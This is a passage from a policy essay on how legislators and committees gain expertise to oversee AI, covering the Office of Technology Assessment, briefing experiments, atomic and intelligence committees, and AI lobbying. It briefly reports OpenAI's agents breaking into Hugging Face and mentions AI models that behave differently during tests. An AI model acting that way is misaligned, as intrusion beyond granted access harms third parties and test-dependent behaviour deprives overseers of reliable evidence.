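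The project's researchers planned to update a database of state legislators with STEM or health backgrounds, track AI bills and the evidence behind them, and send policy briefs to those legislators. They would then check the legislators' bills, committee work and public statements for signs that they had used the briefs. The 2024 description gives plans but no results, so it doesn't show whether this approach works for AI.

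Having scientifically trained legislators explain technical matters to their colleagues is a promising idea because it needs so few people. If one member of a 20-person committee understands why METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol differ so much, that member can explain it to the other 19 before the hearing. A committee would then need one or two trained members rather than a majority, and would gain much less from a fifth or sixth unless they knew about different things. Legislatures with no trained members can't use this approach.

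The disadvantage is that colleagues may all repeat the same mistake. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement is worth little more than the one opinion they copied.

Another risk is that members who know an industry well have often worked in it and may favor it. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Government Priorities are Shaped by the Professional Background of Legislators* describes research on former insurance professionals in 30 US state legislatures in 2011–12. They held about 2.5% of the seats but sponsored just over 6% of the insurance bills. About 48% of the bills they backed helped insurers' profits, compared with 42% of their colleagues' bills. Legislatures with more insurance professionals also considered fewer insurance bills. An increase from none to 5% of members was associated with about 270 fewer bills and amendments per term.

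Some of this may be coincidence, since a state with a powerful insurance industry may both elect more people from it and regulate it less. The 6-point difference in the bills is also modest. Still, after a career in insurance, these legislators could sincerely believe that what helped insurers was good policy, so they didn't have to be corrupt to favor their old industry. A former employee of an AI company could bring the same mixture of knowledge and sympathy to a committee. Colleagues who rely on that person for explanations would have trouble telling the two apart, which is one way capture could begin.

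### From mayors to committees

The results for mayors are the most striking, but mayors can act much more directly than committee members. In March 2020, a mayor could close a park within hours, and the decision could affect deaths within weeks. A committee member has five minutes for questions and one vote, so any benefit from scientific training depends on what other people do, such as a witness correcting a statement or a regulator opening an investigation. Even if scientific training helped mayors a great deal, it might benefit the public much less when the politician sits on a committee.

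Mayors also had better information than a committee that oversees advanced AI. They could see each week whether hospitals were filling up, and those used to reading data could act on that. The committee depends largely on what developers disclose, and scientific training can't make up for missing data.

The Italian results suggest that a member's own judgment might matter most while a problem is new and nobody has written the rules, which is when graduate mayors had an advantage. This describes AI oversight fairly well at present. But most committees don't work as quickly as an emergency requires. By the time a committee reports, other bodies may have settled on a response, as they had by Italy's second wave.

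The studies of MPs are closer to committee work, but they measured which bills MPs backed and how they voted. None of the researchers measured the quality of oversight directly. The close-election method is unlikely to fill this gap for the US Congress, because Congress has so few scientists and engineers, and most of them probably didn't win narrowly.

Hearing transcripts would be a better place to start. Members at a hearing all question the same witness on the same day, so a researcher could compare those with and without scientific training by hiding their names and asking AI specialists to rate each question and follow-up. Follow-ups would probably be more revealing, because committee staff draft many of the opening questions, while members have to think of follow-ups during the exchange.

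## Can advice and training make up for a lack of scientific background?

Congress has so few scientists and engineers that most committees questioning AI developers will have to get their technical knowledge from others. Congress once had an office to provide it, and researchers have since run experiments on how politicians respond to the research they receive.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

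In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Committees that learn about AI from its developers have much the same problem. In 1972 Congress responded to Bartlett's concern by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) is the fullest account of how it worked.

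A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies and appointed its director. By the time it closed in 1995 the office had produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to short background papers and workshop proceedings. A full assessment went through these steps:

1. The chair of a committee requested it, either on their own initiative or because the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members asked. The board could also request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. An ordinary member couldn't.
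2. Staff defined the question, collected information and assembled a panel of outside experts. Congress limited the office to 143 employees in its last decade, so contractors did much of the work.
3. Other experts reviewed the draft. The whole process could take 18 months or more.
4. The board approved the report.
5. The committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could get a summary, according to Transformer. The law also allowed the office to publish its work, with exceptions for matters such as national security.

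The reports set out options but didn't recommend one, so members still had to choose.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had sat on the board, said that the office's analysis of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy new computers saved $368 million, according to the Brennan Center. That is about 17 times the office's largest annual budget. But Grassley supported the office, and his figure depends on what the agency would have spent without the study, which nobody can know for certain.

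The office's work on the Clean Air Act is a clearer example of what advisers can do. Its staff wrote a report on air pollution and supplied modeling to a House and a Senate committee so that members could see the likely consequences of different provisions. A committee of lawyers can't do this modeling itself. Advisers could similarly work out how many developers an AI bill would cover if it applied only above a certain amount of computing power.

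Some legislators rejected findings they disliked. In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against ballistic missiles. OTA studied it and was skeptical. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, said it had been "pretty clear" to the office that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA's staff of trying to discredit the program, though it praised the office's general independence and quality control. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking the office's work on missile defense as "pernicious and distorted" in 1988.

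Specialists from the missile defense program and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. The office's director, John Gibbons, chose three analysts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. A legislator who wanted to know who was right faced Goldman's problem of choosing between rival experts. The program's specialists had an interest in the program, and Gibbons had picked the reviewers who judged his own office's work. An advisory office can therefore add another expert opinion to a dispute without settling it.

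Other reports may have had little effect because they came too late. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House Science Committee, said that the office's reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. As early as 1979, Senator Jim Sasser relayed colleagues' complaints that most of the studies were gathering dust in a warehouse.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising a smaller government, and they ended the office's funding the next year. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the budget, argued that other agencies already did the same work. He admitted that the office had "done a good job". Henry Hyde, another Republican, supported a plan to move most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cut the cost from $22 million to $15 million, but the transfer never happened.

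The way members requested studies probably made the office easier to close. Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until 1995, so every request from a House committee had gone through a Democratic chair. The office's board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, but most Republican representatives had never been able to order a study, so they had less reason to defend the office and more reason to suspect that it served the other party.

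### The campaign to bring it back

Several writers called for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in the autumn of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) warns that lobbyists for AI companies are offering Congress draft bills. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member without advice might find that threshold reasonable, but an adviser could point out that tests of advanced AI rarely give grounds for calling a particular disaster imminent, so the government might almost never be able to use the power.

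*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 360 lobbyists, two and a half times as many people as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could employ. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) also suggests reviving the office.

Congress wouldn't need a new law. It never repealed the old one, so it could revive the office by providing money and appointing a new board. Two provisions of that law would matter for AI:

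- The board can issue subpoenas by majority vote. If all 12 members vote, seven must agree, so at least one from each party would have to support a demand for an AI company's records.
- The office may not operate laboratories or test facilities. It would probably have to pay an outside organization to test a model.

The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is a tiny part of the federal budget, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, says voters often think Congress already has too many staff. In 2019 the House voted to give the office $6 million, but the final law left the money out.

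Packard's complaint about duplication is stronger now than it was in 1995. The technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had 157 staff by August 2023, according to the Brennan Center, which is more than OTA's staff limit. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but doesn't consider it a full replacement. A revived office would need to offer something GAO can't, most obviously a board on which legislators from both parties share responsibility for the work.

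Opponents of reviving OTA can also cite a study that the National Academy of Public Administration conducted at Congress's request. The academy recommended a new science adviser for Congress and stronger existing services, according to *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019). The study is weaker evidence against revival than it seems, because the Congressional Research Service reports that the academy did not evaluate that option, given that Congress was already building up GAO's team.

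Speed is a more serious objection, because developers replace their models in less time than a full study could take. The old office also provided briefings, testimony and short memos, and a new one would presumably need to rely on these much more.

The new office might also avoid subjects that no committee chair wanted to hear about. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set a broad agenda of his own, and the board resented it. He lasted barely a year, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*. His successor, Gibbons, went back to answering requests from committees. An office that survives by answering requests can explain risks that members already worry about, but it may never warn them about risks they haven't thought of. For advanced AI, those warnings could be more valuable than the explanations.

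The old office gave Congress technical analysis from people who had no commercial interest in the issues, but it also had problems with late reports and distrust among Republicans, which Moran overlooks in calling it "a resounding success". The cheapest way to get more of this kind of analysis soon is probably to expand GAO's existing team and give members of both parties more say in what it studies.

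### Briefing mayors in Brazil

Advice can improve decisions only if politicians act on it. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do, with 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay taxes. A local presenter explained what earlier experiments had found about such letters, avoided jargon, took questions and handed out a short summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used reminder letters.

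Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Comparing them with all the others would be misleading, because mayors who choose to spend 45 minutes on tax collection may be keener on it anyway. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, and adjusted for attendance:

Effect of attending = (share using reminders if invited − share using them if not invited) / (share attending if invited − share attending if not invited)

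Municipalities were an estimated 10.3 percentage points more likely to use reminders if their mayor attended because of the invitation. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 31.7% used reminders. Fewer than four in ten invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points.

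This is still an impressive result for such a short session. But the researchers had picked a cheap, simple and uncontroversial policy that a mayor could adopt without persuading a legislature. They also couldn't rule out that mayors would have done the same after a recommendation with no research behind it. A briefing on AI that asked legislators to impose costs on a powerful industry would probably have less effect.

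College-educated mayors were 15 points more likely than others to attend. If Congress offered voluntary briefings on AI, the members who came might likewise be those who needed them least, and the briefings couldn't make up for a lack of scientific background in members who stayed away.

### Linking researchers with congressional offices

*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment on the US Congress. The team randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. In one group, a policy specialist asked each office what it was working on and what evidence it needed. The team then found researchers in that field, trained them to work with legislators and arranged meetings. The other offices received only research material that was already public. The work all concerned policies on children and families.

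| Measure | Offices linked with researchers, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| How much staff valued research for understanding an issue | 7% higher |
| How much they valued it for making specific policy decisions | No clear difference |
| How much they valued it for defending or attacking a proposal | No clear difference |
| Offices that introduced a child or family bill with research language | 23% more |
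| Offices that introduced such a bill without research language | 21% fewer |

The results on bills are more convincing because they come from public records rather than from what staff said. But "research language" includes calls for new studies as well as references to scientific findings, so a bill could qualify by ordering a report, even if nobody read it. The experiment measured what offices wrote, which may not show whether they wrote better laws.

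The 7% difference is weaker evidence. Crowley and colleagues tested three ways of valuing research, and only one showed a difference, with a p-value of 0.04. If the program had no effect, three independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 14% of the time. The survey respondents were staff, mostly legislative assistants, so the experiment doesn't show that any member of Congress changed their mind.

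The program's developers also designed and ran the evaluation. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices in an earlier pilot made 79 requests for evidence, which gave the developers reason to be hopeful. These requests show that at least some offices want help when someone offers it at the right moment.

A version of this program for AI is fairly easy to imagine. Before a hearing, a committee's staff could tell the program that a developer was about to testify on the safety of its agents, and the program could find two people who test such agents for a living. It would be harder to find experts who don't depend on AI companies for money or access.

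Longer programs may achieve more. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article by Crowley and Scott in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an experiment with more than 400 community leaders from schools, police forces, parents' groups and other organizations. Researchers worked with some of them for about five years on preventing drug abuse among young people. Those leaders became twice as likely as the others to identify a program with good evidence behind it, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to run one properly. Few committees could keep up a program for that long, because House members face election every two years and may change committees after each one.

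Training can also give companies more access to the people who oversee them. The Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer. Such a trip is a good way for policymakers to gain some interactional expertise, but they can also absorb the companies' view of which risks are serious.

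### Does evidence change politicians' minds?

People often judge evidence by whether it supports what they already believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If this tendency is strong enough in politicians, they will use better advice only to argue more effectively for their existing views.

Hjort and colleagues tested for confirmation bias, a common form of motivated reasoning, in a second experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors. Each official estimated how much a program for young children would raise test scores, then saw the result of a real study and made a new estimate. Officials with confirmation bias would give more weight to results that pushed them further in the direction they already leaned.

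The officials did the reverse. They moved about 34% of the way towards a result that went against their leaning, and about 22% of the way towards one that reinforced it. For example, an optimist who expected a gain of 10 points would lower the estimate to about 8 after a study that found 4 points, but would raise it to just over 11 after a study that found 16.

These are averages, and about a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all. The program also wasn't a partisan issue, and the officials gave their new estimates within minutes, when they may have felt that the researchers expected them to respond. Hjort and colleagues also cite Vivalt and Coville (2020), who argue that policymakers respond more to good news about a policy than to bad news and so end up too optimistic. This could matter in hearings on AI, where the good news usually comes from the developer.

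Partisan politics can affect what evidence a committee sees in the first place. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang examined US congressional committee reports since 1995, hearings since 2001 and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks, and matched their references to a database of scientific papers. Their main findings appear in Northwestern University's *Science is used differently by policymakers in different parties*:

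- Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control.
- Left-leaning think tanks were five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.
- The two parties shared only 5% to 6% of the papers that they cited, and they tended to cite different papers even on the same issue.

Some of this gap would exist without any bias. There may be thousands of papers on one subject, so two honest committees could easily choose different ones, and a committee on energy prices will cite different research from one on gun violence. But Wang says the overlap was smaller than the researchers expected. Citation counts also can't show whether either party read the papers correctly or learned from them, since a committee can cite 40 papers to support a decision it has already made.

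The researchers also surveyed 3,500 political leaders and public servants. Among the Democratic leaders, 96% trusted scientists at least partly to provide unbiased knowledge, compared with 63.7% of the Republican leaders. A panel of eminent scientists may therefore persuade a committee's Democrats much more than its Republicans.

Advisers inside the legislature may avoid some of this distrust. The Brennan Center describes research in which congressional staff from both parties trusted Congress's own support agencies, and even the most ideological staff trusted them twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. The Brennan Center also argued in 2023 that a new advisory service should begin with subjects on which the parties hadn't yet taken sides, such as AI regulation. The parties may still not have taken sides on AI, since members of both now worry about it, but they will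 if each starts to rely on its own experts.

### Do bills pass because they mention research?

According to the Brennan Center, bills that use research language are 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. Supporters of more scientific advice often quote these figures, and the Center presents them as a sign that access to expertise makes the legislative process more effective.

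The statistic doesn't show that research helped those bills to pass. Influential members have more staff to write careful bills, and committees are more likely to approve what influential members propose. The following invented example has 1,000 bills, and research language makes no difference to any of them:

| | With research language | Without research language |
|---|---|---|
| Bills from influential sponsors | 102 of 340 leave committee (30%) | 30 of 100 leave committee (30%) |
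| Bills from other sponsors | 8 of 160 leave committee (5%) | 20 of 400 leave committee (5%) |
| All bills | 110 of 500 leave committee (22%) | 50 of 500 leave committee (10%) |

Overall, bills with research language are 2.2 times as likely to leave committee as bills without it. The whole gap exists because influential sponsors wrote most of the bills that had it. Among sponsors with similar influence, bills leave committee at the same rate with or without research language, so adding a reference to a study would not improve a bill's chances.

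Researchers can adjust for a sponsor's influence, but other differences are harder to measure. *What predicts legislative success of early care and education policies*, a study of state bills, links success to support from both parties and to unusually effective legislators. It also notes that 96% of federal bills fail. Many members introduce bills mainly to take a position and have little reason to add evidence to a bill they expect to fail. Causation can also run the other way, because staff may put more research into a bill once they know it has a chance.

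Some of the keywords used in this kind of research reveal little about how anyone made a decision. Crowley and Scott explain in Issues in Science and Technology that they counted phrases such as "data collection" and "best practice" in their work on juvenile justice. An AI bill that required a developer to collect data on incidents would presumably count, even if its sponsor had never read a paper on AI.

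The experiment on congressional offices avoids the problem of influential sponsors because the offices that got help were chosen at random. A larger version could track whether bills from the assisted offices passed more often. But that would measure success in lawmaking rather than skill in oversight, since a committee can pass a popular bill full of references and still fail to notice that a developer's safety test left out the most important result.

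### What the member still has to do

Advisers can do much of a committee's technical work, such as checking a developer's figures and drafting questions. A member's own science degree probably adds little to these tasks if the advice is good and arrives on time.

Members still have to decide to use the advice they get, and Boeing's virtual border fence is an example of what can happen when they don't. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a system of sensors, radars and cameras that didn't work properly. Boeing had promised "proven technology" in testimony submitted in 2007. According to the Brennan Center, signs of technical trouble were already apparent that year, but nobody seems to have raised them in oversight. The Center blames a shortage of expertise in Congress. More advisers might well have spotted the trouble, but a committee member would still have had to confront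 Boeing with it.

Requesting advice also takes some knowledge. When Congress was about to close OTA, Senator Daniel Inouye argued for keeping it by asking how many of his colleagues could identify the relevant questions in highly technical material. Legislators who can't do that will also have trouble using such an office. For example, a chair who has never heard of AI models that behave differently during tests won't ask for a study of them. An adviser who is free to suggest topics can help, unless the chair treats the suggestion as Peterson's board did.

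Members also have to judge how much weight the advice deserves. The Brazilian officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but suggestive calculations by Hjort and colleagues indicate that the difference was smaller than statistical theory would recommend. Even if a briefing on AI stated the uncertainty of every result, a member might treat a test with 10 tasks almost like a test with 1,000. A short course in statistics would address that problem more directly than another briefing on AI.

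The hardest task to delegate is following up when a witness gives a true but evasive answer. One practice session with an adviser playing the company's executive would probably prepare a member for this better than another 50 pages of reading.

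## Do committees with more expertise oversee more strictly?

Expertise seems to make a committee more powerful without determining how it uses that power. Members who know enough to question a witness well must also want to do so. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew more about its subject than anyone else in the US Congress. It pushed the officials it oversaw very hard, but mostly to build more. The committees that oversee the intelligence agencies know much less about their subject, and people in both the committees and the agencies describe this oversight as weak.

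### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear programs, and a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* reports that scholars have called it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. The act set no scientific qualification for members, so most of them had to learn on the job. They had unusual advantages:

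- The commission had to keep them "fully and currently informed". From 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty on atomic matters. Other committees couldn't see much of this material.
- They could serve for as long as they liked, and senators didn't have to give up another committee to join. Four of the original 18 members were still there in 1961.
- They had about 20 staff, at a time when the law generally limited a committee to four professionals and six clerks.
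- Every bill on atomic energy went to them. If the two chambers passed different versions, members of the same committee negotiated the compromise.
- From 1951, some decisions, such as sharing restricted data with another country, had to wait 30 days so that the committee could try to block them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional.

Senator Stuart Symington's experience shows how much the secrets mattered. He served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out when he joined the joint committee in 1971.

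The joint committee also insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. In the 1950s the commission's chair, Lewis Strauss, withheld some information because he considered it part of his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Committee members fought him over it, and in 1958 he declined another term. They agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them he shared their view of how to run the commission. McCone later sided with them even against the president's budget.

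This was strict oversight by most standards, but its main purpose was to speed up nuclear development. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 study is the Congressional Research Service's main source, wrote that the committee urged a "willing but cautious" commission to expand its programs. Supporters credit the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. An official who wanted to build a reactor quickly probably had much less reason to worry about the committee than one who hid a document from it.

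### Why Congress abolished it

As commercial reactors came into service, safety campaigners argued that the commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated atomic energy. The joint committee had a similar problem. Craig Hosmer, one of its members, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. A committee that has helped make a decision has little reason to investigate it later. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine program, had within the committee.

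Few other members of Congress could check the committee's work, because they lacked the information and had little interest in the subject. They usually received a single proposal and almost always approved it when the committee was united.

Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator. The House also allowed a second committee to review civilian nuclear power. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of power in January 1977, and both chambers abolished it that August. A law passed that September, included in the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, gave the joint committee's right to information to the committees that took over its work.

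The press reported that liberals in the House wanted to slow nuclear development and give more weight to health, the environment and the spread of weapons. So Congress abolished the committee partly because the majority had changed its mind about nuclear power. Its abolition doesn't prove the committee had served the industry at the public's expense.

The committee's defenders can say that it did what Congress wanted at the time. Green and Rosenthal thought that under ordinary committees the country would have spent much less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. The members were also working towards nuclear power when there were hardly any companies to lobby them, so "capture" only partly describes their position. They and the officials they oversaw had shared a goal from the start.

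The committee's reputation recovered enough that in 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested it as a model for overseeing intelligence. According to Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004), the Commission said the existing intelligence committees "lack the power, influence and sustained capability" to do the job. Congress didn't adopt the idea, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) still described a fundamental divide over whether such a committee would strengthen or weaken oversight.

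The intelligence committees already had a right, in the same words, to be kept "fully and currently informed", but it wasn't enough to make them powerful. The right would also help a committee on AI less, because the Atomic Energy Commission was a government agency and AI developers are private companies. Congress would have to pass a new law to give members a similar right to a developer's test results.

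### What Zegart found in the intelligence committees

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart blames Congress for much of the weakness in its own oversight of intelligence. She measured expertise by members' earlier careers, their years on the committee and the size of its staff. She also counted hearings and bills, and interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and staff.

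| | Intelligence | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier careers | 2 of all 535 members of Congress had worked in an intelligence agency | Typically a third or more of armed services committee members had been in the military |
| Senate committee members who served ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%, Banking 31% |
| House committee members who served ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 5% | Armed Services 32%, Banking 23% |
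| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | 15% fewer | Armed Services 59% more |
| House committee hearings, 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77, Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills a Senate committee considered per year, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118, Commerce 241 |

Term limits make the figures for long service less informative, because few members could reach ten years. The House has limited most members of its intelligence committee to four terms, or eight years, since 1977, and the Senate had its own limit until 2005.

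The hearing and bill counts are also rough because they don't measure quality. Zegart points out that an agency may drop a bad plan because it fears a hearing, which outsiders would see as no oversight. Her interviews support the counts, since nearly everyone she spoke to thought that oversight was bad and getting worse. Low expertise and low activity went together, but secrecy and a lack of public interest could explain both, so her evidence doesn't show that one caused the other.

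She is more convincing about why members don't learn. Voters rarely reward work on intelligence, and members can't tell them much about it anyway. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, made the point that a seat on the committee never wins a member's district a new bridge or road. A senator from Iowa, by contrast, has to learn about farming to keep the job, and farm groups supply the information free. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of the intelligence committee's members came in to read the classified material.

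Term limits make the problem worse. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate committee, said learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight years. Supporters usually argue that the limits stop agencies from winning members over. Zegart replies that Congress has never applied this reasoning to the armed services committees, where the risk is presumably similar. She thinks the limits survive because they let members move on to committees that do more for their voters.

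Her reply shows that Congress is inconsistent, but Rickover's influence over a committee whose members had no term limits suggests that the danger is real. She later told Good Authority, a political science site, that the House still had its limits on committee service and that "Real reform is unlikely."

An intelligence committee that knows its subject may still lack power. By 2004 the Senate intelligence committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to cancel a classified satellite program. According to press reports, the cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and the satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The appropriations committees, which control the money, kept funding it. The joint committee on atomic energy had less of this problem in the Senate, where up to three of its members sat with the appropriators to discuss its budget.

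Members have better reasons to learn about AI than about spying, because voters notice it and many members already get questions about it. Zegart explains in Good Authority that outside groups fill gaps in Congress's knowledge on most subjects but can't when the material is secret. AI is in between, because groups such as METR test models and publish results, but developers and governments keep much of the evidence to themselves.

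### Two theories of specialist committees

Political scientists disagree about why legislatures have specialist committees. Krehbiel argues in *Information and Legislative Organization* that committees exist so that a few members can learn a subject and help the whole chamber make better-informed decisions. If so, a chamber should want committee members whose views resemble its own, because it can trust what they report.

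According to the rival distributive theory, members seek seats on committees that can help their districts or supporters. Farm-state members join the agriculture committee, for example. The theory predicts that committee members will favor the industry they oversee more than their colleagues do, and that the industry will get more money or looser rules than the full chamber would choose on its own.

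An invented example shows why bias matters so much to Krehbiel's theory. Suppose the danger from a type of AI model is either 2 or 8 on a ten-point scale, with equal probability. The chamber wants the strictness of the rules, measured on the same scale, to equal the danger. A committee knows the true figure but wants rules b points looser than the chamber does. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the rules it gets and the rules it wants.

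If the danger is 8, an honest report produces rules of 8, and the committee loses b². A false report of 2 produces rules of 2 when the committee wanted 8 − b, so it loses (6 − b)². Honesty is the better choice when:

b² ≤ (6 − b)², which means b ≤ 3

A committee with a bias of 1 loses 1 by telling the truth and 25 by lying, so it tells the truth. A committee with a bias of 4 loses 16 by telling the truth and 4 by lying, so it will report 2 whatever the danger is. If the chamber knows this, it will ignore the report and set the rules at 5, which is 3 points wrong in either case. If it doesn't know about the bias, it will believe the report, and half the time it will set rules of 2 for a danger of 8.

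A mild bias therefore does little harm, while a large or hidden one can make the committee's knowledge useless or even harmful. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports laboratory evidence that fits the first claim. Two people playing committee members gave information to a third, who made the decision. They improved the decision even when they were biased, but they conveyed less when their biases were more extreme.

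Evidence from Congress is mixed on whether committees differ from their chamber. Krehbiel (1990) used interest groups' ratings of members over four Congresses and, with few exceptions, found no convincing evidence that committees were more extreme than their chamber, though committees are so small that his tests could have missed real differences. *Testing an informational theory of legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) also supports his view, finding that House bills from sponsors without a strong bias tend to go to committees without one. Zegart, however, cites research by E. Scott Adler, who found that half of the appropriations subcommittees consisted of members whose districts stood to gain unusually large benefits from the bills. *The Effects of Measurement and Methods Decisions on Committee Preference Outlier Results* (2008) notes that such studies have produced conflicting results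 with different measures and methods. *The Partisanship of House Committees and Member Self-Selection* calls the evidence that committee seats help members win elections "thin".

The joint committee on atomic energy fits parts of both theories. Congress relied on its judgment, as Krehbiel would expect, and party leaders tried to choose senior members with a reputation for restraint. But its membership changed. None of the 18 original members came from New Mexico, Tennessee or Washington state, which had the main sites where the United States built its first atomic bombs. By 1961, five of the 18 did, according to the Congressional Research Service's membership lists. The distributive theory predicts that kind of change, although the change could also reflect leaders' preference for members who already knew the subject.

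Krehbiel's theory fits the intelligence committees poorly. If the House mainly wanted committees to inform it, it would be unlikely to make members leave just as they became experts. The distributive theory fits them better, because these committees offer voters almost nothing and few members want to stay.

Committees that handle AI could easily come to resemble the atomic energy committee. Representatives from the districts with the most AI engineers and data centers have the strongest reasons both to learn about the industry and to protect it. If Don Beyer was right that few House members follow AI policy seriously, their colleagues may defer to those few, much as Congress once deferred on atomic energy.

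### Lobbying by AI companies

AI companies have greatly increased their spending on federal lobbying. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) put its spending at $50,000 or more for that July to September. These are more recent quarterly totals for Anthropic and OpenAI:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.36 million | $0.56 million |
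| January–March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.20 million |
| July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

The figures come from Fortune (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The $7.5 million in Infobae's headline also includes Nvidia. It exceeds the $5.8 million total in the three companies' own filings because Nvidia reports its spending under a different legal definition.

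Larger companies still spend much more. Meta spent nearly $6 million on lobbying between April and June 2026, and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $5.3 million, according to Issue One. Those totals cover every subject they lobby on. At the start of the year, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025. That count covers anyone who reported lobbying on AI at least once, so it must include many who worked mainly on other issues. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

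Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that lobbying spending doesn't prove that anyone changed a decision, and that the filings list the subjects lobbied on but not the side a company took. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation, but the filings can't establish that. Companies may also lobby because the government has acted against them. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 and that the company's models went offline.

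Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the campaign has been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

Lobbyists may affect a committee's expertise more through what they teach than through what they ask for. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI talked to Congress and federal departments about how to evaluate its most advanced models for cybersecurity, and about frameworks for safety oversight. OpenAI probably knows more than anyone about what went wrong, but it also has an interest in which tests officials come to regard as normal. A company can mislead officials in such a briefing without lying, by describing a test it passed and leaving out one it didn't run.

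Rivalry between companies offers some protection. A chip maker and a company that buys chips may want different export rules, so a committee that hears both will learn things neither would volunteer about itself. When all developers want the same thing, such as limits on their legal liability, the committee needs someone from outside the industry.

### Fellowships and moves between companies and government

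Technical fellows could be that outside source, but critics of industry-linked programs rightly warn that a fellow funded by people with a stake in AI may influence, even unintentionally, which risks a member hears about.

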